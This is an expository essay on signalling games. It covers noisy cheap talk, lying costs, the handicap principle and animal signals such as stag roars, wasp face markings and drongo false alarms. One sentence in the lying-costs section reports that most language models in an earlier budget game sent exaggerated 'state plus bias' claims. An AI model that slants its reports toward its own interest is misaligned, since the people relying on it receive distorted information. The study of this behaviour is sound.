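In *Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender* (Vora and Kulkarni, 2020), the receiver makes the commitment instead of the sender. The sender privately observes a sequence of n symbols. The receiver first announces how it will interpret every possible message, and the sender then sends the message whose interpretation it prefers. The receiver wants to recover as many of the possible sequences as it can without error, even if the sender breaks ties against it.

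The receiver does best by deliberately giving up on some sequences. Vora and Kulkarni mention the boy who cried wolf, and a small version of the story shows why this works. Each day there is a wolf or there isn't. The boy gains 1 if the villagers believe in a wolf that isn't there and loses 2 if they miss a real one. If the villagers interpret each day's report separately, he cries wolf every day and they learn nothing. Suppose instead that he reports on four days at once, and the villagers announce that they will accept only reports with exactly two wolves. To move a wolf from one day to another, the boy must invent one and deny one, which leaves him worse off by 1. So he tells the truth whenever there were exactly two wolves. The villagers recover 6 of the 16 possible histories and are wrong about the other 10.

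If the boy's listeners accept too many histories, he can profit by lying, and if they accept too few, they learn less than they could. Vora and Kulkarni define the sender's information extraction capacity by how fast the largest recoverable set grows as sequences get longer. This capacity depends only on what the sender gains or loses from each mistake. For the boy it is 1 bit a day, the maximum for any source with two states.

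That figure overstates how well the villagers do, because it counts the histories they can recover but doesn't account for how likely those histories are or how badly the villagers misjudge the rest. With 100 days and exactly 50 wolves, the measure gives about 0.96 bits a day, but only 8% of all histories have exactly 50 wolves.

A noisy channel's zero-error capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry messages with no chance of error. Vora and Kulkarni prove that the receiver recovers the truth at the lower of this rate and the sender's information extraction capacity. A better channel therefore helps the receiver only until its zero-error capacity reaches the sender's information extraction capacity.

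For example, suppose a double agent reports each day whether an army stayed in camp, marched north or marched south. The agent gains whenever the defenders confuse north with south, and loses more than that whenever they confuse camp with either march. Three possibilities a day amount to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The defenders can recover exactly 1 bit, for two reasons:

- If two histories differ only in swaps of north and south, the agent prefers each to the other when the other is true, so the defenders can recover at most one of them. Rewriting every "south" as "north" sorts all histories into 2ⁿ such groups, so they can recover at most 2ⁿ histories over n days.
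- If the defenders accept only histories made up of "camp" and "north", every lie confuses camp with a march and costs the agent something. The agent then reports all 2ⁿ of those histories truthfully.

A channel with a zero-error capacity of half a bit a day would limit the defenders to learning half a bit a day. Raising the capacity to 1 bit would double what they learn, but any further increase, even to 1,000 bits, would add nothing.

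### How noise can improve cheap talk

When neither side can commit, a cleaner channel is not always better. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, trace the idea to an example by Roger Myerson in which a carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two possible states. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state. If it doesn't, the receiver cannot tell whether the pigeon got lost or was never sent, and so acts less drastically than if its absence proved the other state. The sender accepts this milder response, so the two can communicate, which they could not do with a reliable messenger.

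The same thing happens in the budget game. With a bias of 0.2 and a clean channel, leaders can say only whether their project needs less or more than 0.1, and the office grants 0.05 or 0.55. Suppose the channel instead replaces one message in sixteen with a word drawn at random from a very large vocabulary, and the office can't tell which messages were replaced. Leaders with large projects then all send one particular word, "high", while leaders with small projects pick any other word at random.

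1. An error almost never produces the word "high", so the office can trust it and grants the midpoint of the upper interval.
2. Any other word may come from a small project or from a garbled "high". The office hedges and grants more than the midpoint of the lower interval.
3. The larger grant makes the low message more attractive to leaders near the boundary, so more of them send it, and the boundary moves up from 0.1 to 0.2.

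A cutoff of 0.2 between small and large projects is consistent with the office's grants. Small projects make up 20% of the total, and large projects whose messages are garbled make up another 5%. A word other than "high" therefore comes from a small project four times in five, with an average need of 0.1, and otherwise from a large one, with an average need of 0.6. After such a word, the office grants 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, and after "high" it grants 0.6. A leader whose project needs exactly 0.2 would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two grants.

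Noise in the channel lowers the office's expected loss from 0.0608 to 0.0533 and the leader's from 0.1008 to 0.0933. The errors do harm, since one large project in sixteen gets only 0.2, but the benefit of a more even split between the messages is larger. The noisy channel also conveys more information about the state, 0.54 bits instead of 0.47.

No mediator could do better than the right amount of noise. A mediator is an impartial go-between who hears the leader's report and passes on a recommendation, possibly a randomised one, which the office is free to ignore. Goltsman, Hörner, Pavlov and Squintani derived the smallest loss any mediator can achieve, which for this game is b(1 − b)/3, or 0.0533 at b = 0.2. Blume and colleagues prove that the right amount of noise always achieves this loss.

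| Arrangement at b = 0.2 | Office's expected loss |
|---|---|
| No communication | 0.0833 |
| Cheap talk on a clean channel | 0.0608 |
| Cheap talk with 1/16 noise, or the best mediator | 0.0533 |
| Office commits to grant any request up to 0.8 | 0.0293 |
| Office always learns the truth | 0 |

The fourth row shows that commitment helps the office more than noise does. Leaders who need less than 0.6 ask for 0.2 more than they need, and the rest ask for 0.8, but the office loses only about half as much as it does with the best mediator.

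Noise matters more when the conflict is larger. At a bias of 0.3, where a clean channel conveys nothing, an error rate of about 13% makes communication possible and cuts the office's loss from 0.0833 to 0.07. The formula gives some improvement for any bias below 0.5.

All this depends on the receiver being unable to recognise an error. If engineers added a checksum, a few extra digits that reveal whether a message has changed on the way, the office would discard garbled messages and read the low words at face value again, and the boundary would return to 0.1. The result also depends on how the agents divide up their vocabulary. If small projects shared a single word and large ones used all the rest, errors would dilute the high message instead, and the boundary would fall. Blume and colleagues prove that a good equilibrium exists, but not that agents would learn it, and babbling is still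 an equilibrium.

Two agents can sometimes produce the randomness themselves. Blume and colleagues describe work by Krishna and Morgan in which the sender and receiver first meet. The sender reveals a little, and both add random messages that together determine whether the meeting succeeds. The sender reveals more afterwards only if the meeting succeeds. Neither agent can change the odds of success alone, and both can end up better off than they would with a single message.

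### Deception or compression?

A sender with two messages and three states must use the same message for at least two states, whatever its motives. Sobel (2012), in *Complexity versus conflict in communication*, notes that communication can also fall short without any conflict, because agents must invest in learning to encode and decode messages. The resulting equilibria have properties similar to those of games with conflict. A vague message is therefore weak evidence that the sender intends to mislead.

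Martínez's *Deception as Cooperation* goes further and treats the sender and receiver as the joint builders of a code. His tool is rate–distortion theory, which gives the fewest bits that a channel needs to keep the average error below a chosen level. In a signalling game, each agent's payoffs define what counts as an error for that agent, so one channel has to serve two standards. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, a forum post, works through his argument with a game that Skyrms had used to illustrate deception. The game has three states, and the conflict lies in two of them. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's:

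| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |

If the sender uses the same signal for states 1 and 2, the receiver can guess between the first two acts and earn 5 on average, or take act 3 and earn 8 for certain. It takes act 3, and the sender gets 10 instead of 2. Skyrms called this deceptive, because in state 1 the signal makes state 2 look more likely than before and the sender profits. Martínez sees the signal as just a codeword for two states, and holds that a codeword cannot be deceptive in itself.

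A narrow channel does not force the sender to use this code. The receiver does best with act 2 in both state 2 and state 3, so a code with one signal for both states would give it all the information it needs. Both codes use two signals, and both convey 0.92 bits if the three states are equally likely, so no measure of bandwidth can distinguish them. Both are also equilibria, but the sender prefers the original code and the receiver prefers the alternative.

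The *Comment* accepts Martínez's mathematics but not his conclusion. It agrees that each side has some power over the other, since a sender can withhold signals and a receiver can withhold actions, but it distinguishes a code that tracks the facts relevant to a decision from one that steers someone else's decision. Its example is a health agency that advises the public against face masks to save them for doctors. The agency has arguably optimised the link between the state of the world and people's actions, but many people would still call the advice dishonest. A reader's reply below the post suggests why: a deceiver exploits the trust built up by most senders, who use a signal in a way that helps anyone who takes it as a description of the world.

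Adding capacity is a more direct test. In Fallis and Lewis's example of three types of female sharing two signals, a third signal would have ended the deception. In Skyrms's game, a sender that has reached its favourite equilibrium would leave a third signal unused or treat it as a synonym, because separating states 1 and 2 would lower its payoff by 8. If a sender keeps lumping states together when it could easily separate them without lowering its payoff, compression no longer explains its behaviour. The test can fail to identify an honest sender that stays vague out of habit or because a finer code takes effort to learn.

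### What people do with richer language

In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, Minozzi and Woon (2024) suspected that the form of the messages caused the over-communication seen in laboratory games. If people can send only exact numbers, they cannot easily send the vague messages the theory requires, such as "somewhere in the upper range", so they name a number and exaggerate it. If so, free text should bring behaviour closer to equilibrium.

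The experiment had 74 participants, mostly students in Pittsburgh. The sender saw a target between −100 and 100 and sent a message, and the receiver then chose a number. Receivers earned most by matching the target. In the first 15 rounds, senders earned most if the receiver's number was 80 above the target, and in the last 15, if it was 40 above. When the gap is 80, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information about the target. Senders in some groups chose their message on a slider, and those in other groups typed whatever they liked.

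| | Numbers only | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between target and receiver's choice | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Average distance between target and choice | 43.6 | 39.0 |

Free text moved behaviour further from equilibrium, toward the truth. Senders rarely used it to be vague. Of the typed messages, 72% were precise, 13% were loose descriptions such as "a medium positive number", 11% said nothing relevant and only 4% gave an interval. Senders were also more honest when they typed a number than when they set one on the slider. With the larger conflict, when the target was 10 points higher, the stated number rose by about 6 points in text and by less than 2 on the slider. This comparison excludes senders who typed no number, who may have been less honest.

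The extra information did little to raise receivers' earnings. With the larger conflict, free text raised the sender's payoff by $1.16 a round, while the receiver's gain of $0.14 was indistinguishable from zero. Minozzi and Woon found that text made receivers 17 percentage points more likely to choose a number between the two players' ideals, where neither can gain without the other losing. Senders' appeals to honesty (in 11% of messages) and fairness (16%) may have contributed to this shift. Each condition had only three sessions, so differences between groups could account for some of these results.

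An experiment with 42 students at Clemson University, published in 2022, came closer to changing only the form of the messages. Senders saw a number from 1 to 5 and wanted receivers to think it was higher. In one version they could send only precise messages such as "The state is 3". In the other they could also send "1, 2 or 3", "2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4 or 5". The five precise messages could already identify every state, so the three new ones mainly let senders be vague.

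| | Precise messages only | Vague messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Messages making the highest possible claim ("The state is 5") | 51% | 34% |
| Average distance between state and message | 1.52 | 1.22 |
| Average distance between message and receiver's choice | 1.30 | 0.98 |

(The distances treat a vague message as its middle value.) When only precise messages were available, 15% of them were true. When vague ones were allowed, senders used them 45% of the time, and 57% of those were true. Many were true but misleading, such as "1, 2 or 3" from a sender who had seen a 1. A count of lies would exaggerate the improvement, because senders had replaced some false statements with equivocation.

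Messages nevertheless became more informative, and receivers trusted them more. Senders with low numbers often switched to vague messages, so fewer of them made precise high claims, and those claims became more reliable. A model fitted to the choices classified about a quarter of participants as moderately honest, meaning they would give up some money to avoid a false statement but not enough to be truthful when every message had to be precise. It attributed the senders' improvement mainly to the new menu of messages. The receivers' greater trust came mostly from shallower reasoning, perhaps because the larger menu was harder to think through.

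## Does making messages costly keep them honest?

In the first example, no machines sold when claims were free, but a charge of 0.4 on each false claim was enough to restart some of the trade. Costs can therefore make messages more honest, provided that a false message costs more than its sender gains from it and an honest message costs less than its sender gains. The amount that honest senders actually pay is much less important.

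### What a fake must cost

The economist Michael Spence made this argument about job markets in 1973. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but can see a diploma. If studying takes able people less effort, a diploma can identify them even when the course teaches nothing useful. Two years later the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that animal signals are reliable because they are a burden. On this view, a peacock's long train shows his quality because a weak male could not survive carrying one. Biologists disputed the idea until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that seemed to confirm it.

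Suppose that being believed is worth 4 to every sender, whether strong or weak, and that receivers believe anyone who sends the signal.

| Cost to a strong sender | Cost to a weak sender | Strong sender's net gain | Weak sender's net gain | Who signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | −1 | Strong only |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | −1 | Neither |
| 0 | 5 | 4 | −1 | Strong only |
| −1 | 5 | 5 | −1 | Strong only |

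No flat fee can separate the two types here, because both gain the same 4 and so make the same decision. The signal separates them only if it costs strong senders less than 4 and weak senders more than 4. In the last two rows, the signal has zero or even negative cost for strong senders, yet it is just as reliable as in the first row.

### One fee for senders with different needs

A cost that is the same for every sender can keep messages honest when senders differ in how much they gain. John Maynard Smith showed this in 1991 with the Sir Philip Sidney game. In the game, a chick is either needy or healthy, and only the chick knows which. It can beg, at a cost, or stay silent, and the parent then feeds it or keeps the food.

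Suppose food raises a needy chick's fitness (its expected success in surviving and breeding) by 0.8 and a healthy chick's by 0.3, and giving the food away lowers the parent's fitness by 0.2. Parent and chick share half their genes, so under natural selection, a gain or loss to one counts as half that amount to the other.

| | Chick's gain from being fed | Parent's gain from feeding it |
|---|---|---|
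| Needy | 0.8 − ½ × 0.2 = 0.7 | ½ × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Healthy | 0.3 − ½ × 0.2 = 0.2 | ½ × 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.05 |

Every chick wants the food, but the parent does best by feeding only the needy ones. If begging costs between 0.2 and 0.7, only needy chicks find it worthwhile, so the parent can trust them. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) gives the general condition that the cost must lie between the net gains that non-needy and needy chicks get from being fed.

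Keeping begging honest this way can leave both chick and parent worse off than if chicks never begged. Suppose begging subtracts 0.3 from a chick's gain and half of all chicks are needy. With honest begging, the chick gains ½ × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.20 on average. The parent shares half of the chick's loss through their common genes, so it gains ½ × (0.2 − 0.15) = 0.025. If chicks never begged, the parent would do best to feed them all, and the chick would gain 0.45 and the parent 0.075. Carl Bergstrom and colleagues raised this problem in 1997, because it is hard to see how evolution would lead from the better arrangement to the worse one. The comparison depends on how common need is. If only one chick in ten were needy, the parent would feed no silent chicks, and honest begging would benefit both.

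Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, had two programs play the game and learn by trial and error from their rewards. The programs mostly learned to do without signals. With one set of payoffs, the beneficiary learned never to signal in 83% of runs, and the donor learned never to give in 97%. With another set, the donor learned to give every time in 95% of runs. But the beneficiary's need never changed during a run, so a signal could not have given the donor new information. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the programs would have learned if need had varied.

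### Cheap signals and partial honesty

If faking a signal costs a sender less than it gains them, signals won't be fully honest, but they can still carry some information. In the earlier example, being believed is worth 4 to a sender. Suppose that 30% of those senders are strong. The receiver gains 1 by accepting a strong sender, loses 1 by accepting a weak one, and gets 0 by rejecting. The signal costs weak senders 1 and strong senders less.

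1. If only strong senders signalled, the receiver would accept every signal, and weak senders would start to signal too.
2. If everyone signalled, the receiver would lose 0.4 on average by accepting (0.3 − 0.7), and so would reject them all.
3. In between, the receiver is indifferent when as many weak senders as strong ones signal. There are 70 weak senders for every 30 strong ones, so this happens when weak senders signal 3/7 of the time.
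4. Weak senders are indifferent when 4 times their chance of acceptance equals their cost of 1, so the receiver must accept a quarter of signals. Strong senders pay less, so they always signal.

This is a partially honest equilibrium, which biologists call a hybrid equilibrium. The next table shows what happens as the signal becomes more costly, assuming it always costs strong senders a fifth of what it costs weak ones.

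| Cost to a weak sender | Weak senders who signal | Signals accepted | Strong sender's average gain | Receiver's average gain | Bits conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 25% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 43% | 50% | 1.6 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 43% | 75% | 2.4 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.88 |

Raising the cost of a signal from 1 to 3 does not reduce bluffing in equilibrium. A higher cost discourages weak senders at first, but receivers then find signals more reliable and accept more of them, which makes bluffing attractive again. The equilibrium bluffing rate depends on the receiver's gains and losses, and it falls to zero only when the cost exceeds 4. Until then, only strong senders benefit from a higher cost, because receivers accept their signals more often.

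Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* (2013) describes this kind of equilibrium in a nest. Hungry chicks would always beg, less hungry ones would beg some of the time, and parents would feed only some of the chicks that begged. Blue-footed booby parents sometimes ignore intense begging for up to 20 minutes before they give any food, but Hugh Drummond, who studies the birds, told the magazine that the parents might just be waiting for the food to be digested enough to bring up. *Communication without common interest* (Rubin, Bruner and colleagues, 2020) found partially honest communication between people in the laboratory when signals cost too little to align the players' interests.

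A population may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Kane and Zollman generated 1,000 random versions of the Sir Philip Sidney game in which honest begging was an equilibrium, and started each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies. The strategies then spread according to their success. In almost half of the games, very few starting mixtures led to honest begging. It was most likely to evolve when begging cost only just enough to deter healthy chicks. In a similar set of games where begging cost too little for full honesty, partial honesty evolved much more readily, except when begging cost almost nothing.

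Kane and Zollman then gave chicks both a high-cost signal and a low-cost one, so that either outcome was possible in the same population. Partial honesty was more likely in the vast majority of games. Full honesty was more likely only if the high-cost signal cost little more than the minimum and the low-cost one cost almost nothing. Wagner similarly found in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* that separating equilibria seldom emerged in Spence's education model and that partially communicative mixtures were important.

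Kane and Zollman's simulations left out mutation and chance. In their model, populations near the partially honest equilibrium circle around it: trust encourages bluffing, bluffing destroys trust, and bluffing then stops working. Random events could make such a population stop signaling altogether. *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria* (Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton, 2025) tested this with simulated individuals and random events. Populations still reached partial honesty and stayed there over a range of signal costs.

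### Does honesty depend on what honest senders pay?

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, argue that honest signallers need not bear a real cost, and that biologists should abandon Zahavi's principle, which is usually taken to require such a cost. They work out every way of assigning costs to signals that makes honesty stable in a broad class of games, and find that the cost to honest senders can take any value, including zero or a negative one.

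A small example shows why. Suppose a parent does best to give a chick exactly the amount q that it needs, each unit of food is worth 1 to the chick, and the parent gives whatever amount z the chick requests. Let the chick's payoff be

z − (z − q) − (z − q)² + D = q + D − (z − q)²

The first term is the food. The next two are the penalty for exaggerating, and D is how much begging changes an honest chick's payoff. Asking for 0.1 too much brings 0.1 more food but incurs a penalty of 0.11, so the chick does best by requesting exactly q. This is true whether begging exhausts the chick (D = −0.5), has no net effect (D = 0) or benefits it as exercise (D = +0.5). Honesty requires only that the penalty rise at least as fast as the benefit when a chick asks for more than it needs.

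Számadó and colleagues call this cost a trade-off, because a sender that gains in one way by exaggerating must lose in another. They point out that Grafen's model depends on such a trade-off. His signallers differ in how much a slightly larger signal costs them, and selection favours honest signals despite their cost. István Zachar, one of the team, says in *Why are some animal and human signals honest while others are deceptive*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, that the real question is what a sender would have to give up to fake the signal.

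Quanta Magazine reports that begging has a low cost in most bird species. Kane and Zollman list several studies that found low costs for animal signals, and one on begging and predators that found a high cost. *One problem, too many solutions* (Számadó, Czégel and Zachar, 2019) shows that low costs may be no problem for honesty, although they are a serious one on a strict reading of the handicap principle. Earlier models assumed that a given call costs every chick the same, and they predicted a single cost that keeps begging honest, proportional to what the parent loses by giving up the food. If the cost can depend on the chick's condition, a cost proportional to what the chick gains also works, as do infinitely many combinations of the two, some of them negative. Biologists therefore learn little from measuring the cost of begging until they know how it varies between hungry and well-fed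 chicks.

To establish that a peacock's long train is an honest signal, one would likewise have to compare how much the same train handicaps a weak male and a strong one. Showing that it slows a male's escape from predators would not be enough. A mixture of honest and bluffing males would also look different from full honesty. All the strong males and some of the weak ones would have long trains, and peahens would sometimes reject long-trained males.

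### A test with students

Experimenters can easily change what a signal costs a student, which is hard to do with birds. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, ran a signalling game with 196 students in Budapest. In each round, half the players were signallers, split evenly between "high-quality" and "low-quality", though the screen called them only blue and yellow. A signaller chose one of two meaningless symbols, and a receiver who saw the symbol decided whether to hand over a resource. Signallers earned 1,200 forints if they got the resource, and receivers earned the same if they gave it to a high-quality signaller or refused a low-quality one.

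The experiment had nine versions, and each group played three of them. The versions independently varied what high-quality signallers paid for the second symbol and how much more that symbol cost than the first. High-quality signallers received 100 forints for the second symbol, paid nothing or paid 100.

| Extra cost of the second symbol | Honest signals | Receivers' decisions that followed the signal | Correct decisions by receivers |
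|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| 1,500 for everyone | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low-quality, 200 for high-quality signallers | 71% | 66% | 58% |

Guessing would have given about 50% in each column. The amount high-quality signallers paid made no significant difference to honesty. When they received 100, 59% of signals were honest, compared with 57% when they paid nothing and 60% when they paid 100. In the last rounds of the versions with unequal extra costs, more than 90% of low-quality signallers kept to the first symbol, but only about 65% of high-quality signallers used the second. Most of the remaining failures therefore came from high-quality signallers who did not signal their quality, rather than from low-quality signallers who bluffed.

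The experiment gives good evidence that unequal costs matter, but weaker evidence that the amount honest senders pay does not matter. That amount varied by only 200 forints, while the prize was 1,200. Even the high-quality signallers who received 100 forints for the honest symbol could have received 300 for the other one, so they still gave up money by being honest. Számadó and colleagues also took the handicap principle to predict honesty when high-quality signallers paid 100 forints for either symbol. A defender of the principle could reject that prediction, because an equal fee for both symbols gives nobody a reason to prefer one.

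Defenders of the handicap principle can also point to experimental evidence. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite a study of blue jays in which honesty persisted when signalling costs were high and disappeared when they were low. This result fits the trade-off account too, because raising the cost of signals also raises the cost of faking them. Some bluffing does not refute the handicap principle, because the principle does not require every signaller to be honest. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* concluded in 1993 that perfect honesty would almost never occur.

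Much of the disagreement is about the definition of a handicap, which Számadó and colleagues acknowledge biologists have never agreed on. If a handicap is a signal that a weak sender could fake only at a loss, both Grafen's model and the Budapest experiment support the principle. If it is a signal that must harm even honest senders, the mathematics shows that honesty doesn't require one. The second definition could mislead a designer because it suggests charging everyone, whereas in the first table of this section, a charge that fell only on weak senders was enough.

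### When lying itself is costly

A cost of lying falls only on false messages, which are the ones it needs to discourage. It can come from the work of falsifying accounts, a dislike of lying or penalties after an audit. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds this cost to Crawford and Sobel's game, in which a project leader wants a budget that exceeds the project's true need t by b. A leader who claims a need of m loses an extra k(m − t)², so the loss grows faster than the size of the lie, and k sets its overall scale.

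Almost every leader exaggerates in the resulting equilibrium, and the finance office corrects for it. With b = 0.2 and k = 1, a leader who needs 0.5 claims 0.69, which the office correctly reads as 0.5. If the leader honestly claimed 0.5, the office would read it as 0.32. Leaders therefore incur the penalty for lying without deceiving the office. Because no claim can exceed 1, leaders with the largest needs all claim 1, and the office cannot tell them apart.

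Kartik's formulas give these results for a bias of 0.2:

| Lying cost k | Needs the office learns exactly | Exaggeration just below that limit | Office's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 | Below 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.0212 |
| 1 | Below 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.0017 |
| 4 | Below 0.92 | 0.05 | Less than 0.0001 |

The leader benefits from lying costs too. At k = 1 its expected loss is 0.071, including 0.029 in lying costs, compared with 0.101 without them. Lying costs also let messages convey information when interests conflict more sharply, since the bias at which messages stop being informative rises from 0.25 to k + 0.25.

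Counting false statements would badly understate how much this channel conveys. At k = 1 nearly every message is false if taken literally, yet the office learns the exact need of 73% of projects. The count would fall only slowly as the penalty for lying rose, since even at k = 4 most leaders still exaggerate by about 0.05.

Gullible receivers can have the same effect as a lying cost. If a receiver takes messages at face value with probability q, a leader who exaggerates too much risks getting a bigger budget than they want. Kartik shows that this risk acts like a lying cost of k = q/(1 − q), so a one-in-two chance of meeting a gullible receiver gives k = 1. The claim with the lowest lying cost is then "state plus bias" instead of the truth, and most of the language models in the budget game also sent that claim. Gullible receivers may partly explain why people reveal more in cheap-talk experiments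 than the theory predicts, since senders in those experiments do meet receivers who trust too much.

### When longer messages cost more

Detailed messages often take more time and words to send, whether or not they are true. In *Not so cheap talk*, Hertel and Smith (2012) study the budget game with messages that carry different fees. The first message is free, the second costs c, the third costs 2c, and so on, and the fees are the same for every sender. With a bias of 0.2, there are at most two budgets to choose between, and the outcome depends heavily on which one requires the costly message. The first four rows of the table use their examples, and the fifth applies their formula to a much higher fee. The leader's loss includes the fees.

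| Fee | Boundary between small and large projects | Office's expected loss | Leader's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.0608 | 0.1008 |
| 0.01 to claim a large project | 0.12 | 0.0569 | 0.1057 |
| 0.01 to claim a small project | 0.08 | 0.0649 | 0.1057 |
| 0.02 to claim a large project | 0.14 | 0.0532 | 0.1104 |
| 0.20 to claim a large project | 0.50 | 0.0208 | 0.1608 |

When messages are free, too many leaders claim large projects. A fee on that claim makes the groups claiming large and small projects more even, and so makes the messages more useful. With a fee of 0.02, the office does slightly better than with the best possible mediator, whose limit is 0.0533. The logic is the same as in the Sir Philip Sidney game, because the fee is the same for everyone but leaders with larger needs gain more by paying it.

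The same fee of 0.01 makes communication worse if agents happen to use the message that carries the fee for small projects. Both arrangements are equilibria, and the fee does not determine which one the agents learn. The leader also loses more than the office gains in every row with a fee. The right amount of noise, by contrast, gave the office almost the same loss as the 0.02 fee and lowered the leader's loss to 0.0933.

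Message costs also reduce detail when the sender and receiver have no conflict of interest. Hertel and Smith give the example of an adviser who wants a student to succeed but leaves out some helpful information because saying it takes effort. In their model, if each further message costs 0.01 more than the last, an adviser with exactly the student's interests uses only four messages. The most costly one covers about 11% of possible states, while the free one covers 36%. If the step is 0.05, the adviser uses two messages. Above 0.25, the adviser uses only the free message, which then tells the student nothing.

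## What do animal signals show about form and honesty?

The resources a signal uses up can help keep it honest, but so can physical limits and punishment. A toad cannot croak much more deeply than its body allows. A paper wasp's facial markings take almost no resources to produce, but rivals attack wasps whose markings exaggerate their strength. Alarm calls have neither safeguard, and some birds give false ones to steal food. These cases are the closest biological evidence on whether a wider range of expression makes signals less honest.

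### Signals that anatomy limits

Biologists call a signal an index if its form depends physically on the quality it indicates. In many frogs and toads, size matters most in fights over mates, and larger males have deeper calls. Beecher (2021), in *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, cites an experiment in which recordings of deep calls were enough to keep smaller males from attacking. *Formants provide honest acoustic cues to body size in American alligators* mentions a spider whose weight determines how its web vibrates, so a rival can judge its strength from the vibrations.

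In mammals, the best acoustic guides to size include formants, the resonances of the vocal tract. *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations*, a review, reports this relationship in dozens of species. The vocal tract acts roughly like a tube closed at one end, so the gap between neighbouring formants is about

gap = speed of sound ÷ (2 × length of the vocal tract)

A longer tract brings the formants closer together, and listeners hear a larger animal. But an animal can stretch its vocal tract. As *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size* describes, red deer stags pull the larynx down during roaring contests, which makes them sound larger than they are. Here are the gaps for two imaginary stags if sound travels at 350 metres per second:

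| | Relaxed vocal tract | Fully stretched vocal tract |
|---|---|---|
| Small stag | 350 Hz (50 cm) | 269 Hz (65 cm) |
| Large stag | 292 Hz (60 cm) | 224 Hz (78 cm) |

A small stag that lowers its larynx to stretch its vocal tract sounds larger than a large stag that doesn't. When both stretch as far as they can, the large stag again has the smaller gap between formants. The breastbone stops the larynx from going any lower, and *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency* describes the gap at that limit as a reliable guide to size. As with the project leaders who had to pay for lying, all the senders exaggerate, but listeners can still tell them apart.

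The same feature can be an index in one species and not in another. Pitch reveals size in toads but is unrelated to body weight in adult stags. It is also a poor guide to height among people of the same sex, although listeners strongly associate a deep voice with a large body. Listeners may therefore trust a feature that anatomy doesn't constrain. When anatomy does fix a feature, that feature can carry little other information. If the depth of a croak depends on body size, for example, it can't also indicate where to find food.

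### Badges that rivals test

In spring, queens of the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* fight for dominance before they start nests. Queens whose black facial markings are more broken up tend to be better fighters, and wasps use the markings to judge strangers. Producing the markings has no clear drawback, so a weak wasp should benefit from having the markings of a strong one.

Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, tested why this bluff doesn't spread. They painted some queens to look like the top quarter of the population, and gave others the same amount of paint without changing their pattern. Independently, they treated some queens with a hormone mimic that makes wasps behave more dominantly. Each treated queen then spent two hours with an untreated stranger of similar weight. They ran 81 of these contests,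 about 20 for each combination of treatments.

| Treated queen | Aggression from the rival | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged face and behaviour | Low | Usually settled and stable |
| Stronger face only | Higher | More likely to switch after one wasp had submitted |
| More dominant behaviour only | Low | More likely to remain unsettled |
| Both | Low | Usually settled and stable |

Queens whose faces signalled greater strength suffered only if they didn't behave like strong fighters. Tibbetts and Izzo explain this by the rival's own interest. A rival that meets a queen with a strong face but weak behaviour may be able to win, so it keeps fighting to find out. The attacks harm the bluffer even though the rival isn't trying to enforce honesty.

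Understating strength can also provoke aggression. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* describes an experiment on a cooperative fish with a dark facial stripe. Fish whose stripes researchers darkened received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and fish whose stripes they paled received 1.5 times as much.

This safeguard works only when rivals test the badge. Tibbetts and Izzo note that in short contests over things of little value, wasps rely on the face whether or not it is accurate. Dawkins and Guilford (1991) predicted such behaviour in *The corruption of honest signalling*. A full assessment takes time and energy and can be dangerous, so when the extra information is worth little, receivers should settle for a signal that is easier to assess but less reliable. A bluffer could therefore gain from many brief encounters and lose in a few long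 ones. The wasp experiment measured the losses in long encounters, but not whether they outweigh the gains over a season.

### Alarm calls that nothing ties to the truth

Fork-tailed drongos in the Kalahari Desert follow other animals, including meerkats and birds called pied babblers. They give alarm calls when they see a predator, and the animals they follow run for cover. But when one of these animals finds a large piece of food, a drongo may give the same kind of call with no predator in sight and take the food the animal drops. Flower et al. (2014) studied 64 drongos and report that stolen food made up 23% of their diet by weight. According to National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk*, which covers Flower's earlier work, about half the thefts involved a false alarm.

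Babblers keep responding because a mistake in the other direction could be fatal. Suppose a babbler loses 1 by fleeing from a false alarm and L by ignoring a true one. If a share p of alarms is true, fleeing costs it 1 − p on average and ignoring the alarm costs it pL. The babbler should therefore flee as long as

p > 1 ÷ (1 + L)

| Loss from ignoring a true alarm (L) | Share of alarms that can be false before fleeing stops paying |
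|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

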